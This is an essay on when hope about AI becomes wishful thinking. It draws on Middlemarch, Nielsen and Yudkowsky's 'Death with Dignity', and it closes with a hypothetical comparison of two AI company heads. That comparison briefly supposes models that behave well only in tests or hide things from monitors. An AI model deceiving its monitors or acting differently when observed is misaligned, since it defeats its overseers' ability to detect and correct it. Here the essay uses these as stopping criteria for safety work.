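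Even when nobody else is at risk, it matters which decisions the hopeful assumption affects. Suppose a team is working on a way to make an AI safe. The method has a 10% chance of working if they put their hearts into it and 2% if they are discouraged. They could also prepare a backup, such as a reliable way to shut the AI down, which would work 30% of the time if the method failed. These invented figures give three results:

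- If they are hopeful and keep the backup, their chance of success is 37% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30).
- If they are discouraged and keep the backup, it is 31% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30).
- If they are hopeful and skip the backup, because they are acting as if the method will work, it is 10%.

A team's hope improves its chances if it affects only how hard the team works. If the team also relies on hope when deciding whether to keep a backup, it does worse than a pessimistic team that prepared for failure. Setting doubts aside becomes wishful thinking when it influences decisions that should depend on the real odds, such as whether to keep a backup or release a product.

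Pettit also compares hope to a plan, such as deciding to go to the cinema tonight and not thinking about it again. He says a plan stands only until new evidence arrives, but hope is supposed to stand whatever the evidence. A hopeful person could keep most of the benefit of hope and still let new evidence change her mind, as she would with a plan. She could decide now to review the evidence every six months, and decide what result would make her stop hoping. Between reviews, she can reasonably ask her friend not to bring up the evidence.

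### Fred Vincy and the banker

McGeer (2004), in *The Art of Good Hope*, asks what kind of hope serves people best, rather than how much they should have. She takes her examples from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, in which Fred Vincy, a young man with expensive habits, owes £160. He expects to cover it with a present from his uncle, good luck or clever horse trading, and gets his friend Caleb Garth to guarantee the debt. When the money doesn't appear, Garth's wife and daughter have to give up their savings. McGeer calls this wishful hope, in which a person wants an outcome but leaves it to other people or luck to provide it.

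Nicholas Bulstrode, a rich banker, works hard for what he believes is God's cause. He has also found the missing daughter of the widow he wants to marry, and he hides this from the widow so that her fortune will come to him. He tells himself that nobody would put the money to better use. McGeer calls this wilful hope. She thinks wilful hopers are driven by the fear that they will count for nothing if they fail, and that they end up treating other people as means to their goals.

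An optimist hopes as Fred does if he expects engineers, or AI itself, to solve alignment in time but never checks their progress. The head of an AI company hopes as Bulstrode does if he is sure the technology is safest in his hands and conceals test results that might slow him down. Pessimists can be wilful too. A campaigner who exaggerates a laboratory result to frighten legislators is using his audience for what he thinks is a good cause.

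McGeer contrasts both with responsive hope. In the novel, most of the town suspects a doctor, Lydgate, of taking Bulstrode's money to keep quiet about a death. Dorothea Brooke's friends advise her to stay out of it, but she asks Lydgate for the truth, wants his honest opinion of the hospital she may pay for, and then stands by him. McGeer thinks people who hope well support one another's hopes, partly by questioning whether a goal is worth having or a plan can work.

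*Middlemarch* shows what these kinds of hope look like, but a novel isn't evidence of how common they are or how often they succeed. McGeer says that belonging to a responsive group may not make people more likely to get what they hope for, though it should keep them from staying in despair. A group whose members all hope for the same thing can also sustain an illusion, even if they question one another kindly, so at least some of the questions need to come from people who don't share that hope.

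### Getting lost in daydreams

According to Milona, Martin worries that hope can turn into fantasy. A student who hopes to get into a certain college may imagine attending its classes and living in its dormitories. This can strengthen her commitment, and imagining herself writing her application may give her ideas for it. But if she only imagines already being at the college, she may lose touch with what getting in requires. As an example of bad advice, Martin cites Wallace Wattles, a self-help author who told readers to picture what they wanted as if they already had it.

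Milona replies that Wattles's readers were wasting their time because they falsely believed that imagining something attracts it, not because they hoped. He argues that a person's hope is tied to what she thinks possible, so a student who thinks she could get into a state university but not a famous private one should tend to have hopeful daydreams about the state university. If she daydreams about the famous one anyway, she is only playing, as fans do when they imagine living in *Star Trek*. Milona thinks the real danger is wishful thinking, because a hopeful person's desire is closely connected to her estimate of the chances and may push it up. He says he knows of no data on whether hope has this effect.

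Milona's point about limits is reasonable for college applications but gives little protection against wishful thinking about AI. Someone who believes superintelligence could do almost anything will consider the end of disease, ageing and poverty possible, so imagining any of it will count as hope. She might do better to check what she daydreams about. If she often pictures the cures and never the safety tests, clinical trials or laws that would have to come first, Martin's warning applies to her, whether the fault lies in her hope or in her beliefs.

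### Optimists about technology

Techno-optimism is a hopeful view of technology in general, which the technology investor Marc Andreessen defended in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* credits him with getting many things right, but argues that technology has become so powerful over the past century that straightforward techno-optimism is out of date. It compares this view to early economic theories, which were often right for the economies of their time and wrong for later ones.

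In 2022, the philosopher John Danaher defined techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. Oddly, this excludes someone who thinks technology will make a bad world much better, but not good. He found strong versions of the view hard to justify, partly because it is hard to predict how technologies will develop and what they will do. The modest version he defended relies on human agency, so it is closer to a conditional claim that AI will go well if people act well than to a forecast. Anyone who holds it still has to say how likely people are to act well.

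Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes coming to a hopeful view through a personal crisis. He worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015, and later began to fear that science would one day discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, simple way for a small group to do catastrophic damage. He thinks superintelligence would probably make that discovery happen sooner. He considered changing careers and taking his book on neural networks offline.

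Nielsen looks for a way to be optimistic without denying the danger. By optimism he means an active stance, not a forecast. A wise optimist accepts the risk and works to reduce it, while a foolish one is like a man with cancer who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong. Nielsen recommends "coceleration", which means speeding up work on safety along with work on what AI can do, including kinds of safety that companies have no commercial reason to provide. He also warns that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm if it belonged to a dictator or a doomsday cult. People who convince themselves that AI won't rebel sometimes stop their inquiry before considering this and conclude that all will be well.

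The cancer comparison is fair to people who haven't looked at the evidence. But it assumes that the diagnosis is correct, and an optimist may have studied the case for catastrophe and found it weak. Nielsen says he takes the danger as a premise and won't argue for it in detail, so he gives little help to someone trying to decide whether the danger is real. He also calls estimating probabilities and dates an outsider's view, and prefers to imagine good futures. People who build AI can change the dates, but they also need to find out whether their safety work is succeeding, and it would help to have written down what they expected.

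### Hoping without expecting to succeed

On April Fool's Day in 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity". The title was partly a joke, but he meant the argument. He thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment, and he saw that people who cared only about survival would struggle to keep going, because doubling a near-zero chance still leaves it near zero. He suggested that they try to help humanity die with more dignity.

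*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* lists the choices open to someone in this position. She can change her psychology, which is hard. She can change her beliefs and decide that she can make survival likely after all. The post calls this hope, but it is wishful thinking if she does it for comfort. Or she can do as Yudkowsky proposes and change her goal from survival to raising the odds of survival, which she can make progress towards even if humanity dies.

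Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so a person earns one point for each doubling of those odds. Going from a 1% chance to 2% earns about one point, and so does going from 50% to 67%, though the second adds 17 times as much to humanity's chance of survival. This measure may encourage people when the chances are poor, but it could also mislead them. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A safe project would raise it to 2%, while a risky one has a 10% chance of raising it to 30% and otherwise does nothing. The safe project is worth about one point and the risky one about half a point on average. But the risky project gives humanity an average chance of survival of 3.9%, nearly twice the 2% from the safe one.

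Much of the essay is about how to behave. Yudkowsky tells people not to give up, panic in public or tell comforting lies. He also rejects a strategy close to the one Pettit recommends, which is to act as if a favourite scheme will work because we are doomed if it doesn't. Yudkowsky objects that people seldom stop after one such assumption. Someone who sets aside five independent doubts, each with an even chance of being justified, is planning for a situation that has about a 3% chance of being real (0.5⁵). He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because some people kept facing the facts and were ready to use unexpected luck.

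An optimist could follow nearly all of this advice, because facing the facts doesn't require a high p(doom). But one of Yudkowsky's rules would make it hard for a pessimist to become more hopeful. He says that in a new and complicated field, a plan that seems 40% likely to work has no chance, and one that seems certain to work may have only about a 50% chance. Such plans do often fail for reasons nobody foresaw, but someone who applied this discount to every plan would ignore a series of moderately promising results. They would need a way to tell when the discount had become too large.

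*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* questions whether "dying with dignity" is the right attitude even if Yudkowsky is right about the odds. It calls the phrase "demotivating and depressing" and prefers a card-game expression, "playing to your outs", which means playing for the few cards that could still save you. It also acknowledges that people respond differently to such phrases, so preferring either slogan is weak evidence of maturity. The philosopher Mara van der Lugt has a gentler name, "hopeful pessimism", for expecting things to go badly while still working for something better.

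### Four signs

An observer can't see whether someone's hope is wishful or responsive, but she can look at what the person does. Four things are worth checking:

- Does the plan say how it could fail? Fred Vincy never asked what would happen if his uncle gave him nothing. A useful answer names particular failures that the person could notice in time, since "there are always risks" commits her to nothing.
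- Did she decide in advance when she would stop? This lets her put doubts aside while she works, as Pettit recommends, without ignoring them for ever. The condition should be specific enough for someone else to tell when she has reached it.
- Does she spend money and time on the bad case? A person who says there is a 10% chance of disaster, and prepares for none, isn't acting on her own estimate.
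- How does she treat critics? Dorothea asked for the facts before offering support. Inviting critics to a meeting is easy, so it is better to check whether they can see the evidence, publish what they find and sometimes change a decision.

Nadia and Owen, two invented people, each run an AI company. Each is about to train a more capable model and thinks there is a 90% chance that it will cause no serious harm.

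| | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| **How it could fail** | Her plan names three ways, including a model that behaves well only in tests. | His plan says that his team has always solved such problems. |
| **When to stop** | She will stop training if the model hides something from its monitors in more than 1 in 1,000 test tasks. | He will stop if "serious concerns" arise. |
| **The bad case** | She spends $10 million on a way to recall the model and limit the damage. | He will deal with problems if they happen. |
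| **Critics** | She pays a well-known critic to look for faults and lets him publish them. | He calls the same critic a doomer and ends his access to the company's models. |

Halfway through training, both companies find that their model hides something in 3 out of 1,000 tasks. Nadia stops training and loses a contract because of the delay. Owen decides that the test was unrealistic and continues. He could be right, but he never said beforehand what result would worry him, so even he can't easily tell whether his schedule is influencing his view of the test.

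Owen's spending also doesn't match his forecast. Suppose serious harm would cost $1 billion and a recall system like Nadia's would halve the damage. The system would be worth its $10 million if the risk exceeded 2% (10 ÷ 500). Owen says the risk is 10%, but by refusing to pay, he is acting as if it were below 2%, or as if losses to other people didn't count.

Both models may turn out to be harmless, in which case Owen will have saved $10 million and kept his customers. The signs show that Nadia has left herself ways to find out if she is wrong and to limit the harm. They don't show whose model is safer, and some of them can have ordinary explanations, such as a cautious lawyer.

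People who don't run AI companies can apply the same checks to their own lives. An optimist might stop saving for retirement because she expects AI to make everyone rich, and a pessimist might stop because she expects nobody to live that long. Both should ask what they will live on at seventy if they are wrong.

Organisations that warn about AI should also be able to admit that a plan has failed. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky helped to found, began a research push in 2017, and in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed". MIRI has since said that it should drop any of its typical beliefs or strategies that turn out to be wrong. This is to its credit. But MIRI already believed that alignment was difficult, so a failed alignment project was probably easier to admit than a mistaken warning would be.

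### What two companies promised

When OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI, they acknowledged that progress might one day become too fast to be safe, so they do fairly well on the first sign. But the letter did not commit either company to slowing down, so we cannot use it to judge whether they keep their promises.

We learn more about OpenAI's conduct from its decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But the letter hadn't required this, and a company can be careful once without committing to be careful again. To judge OpenAI's next decision by these signs, outsiders would need to know beforehand which test results would stop a release, and someone outside the company would need to see the results.
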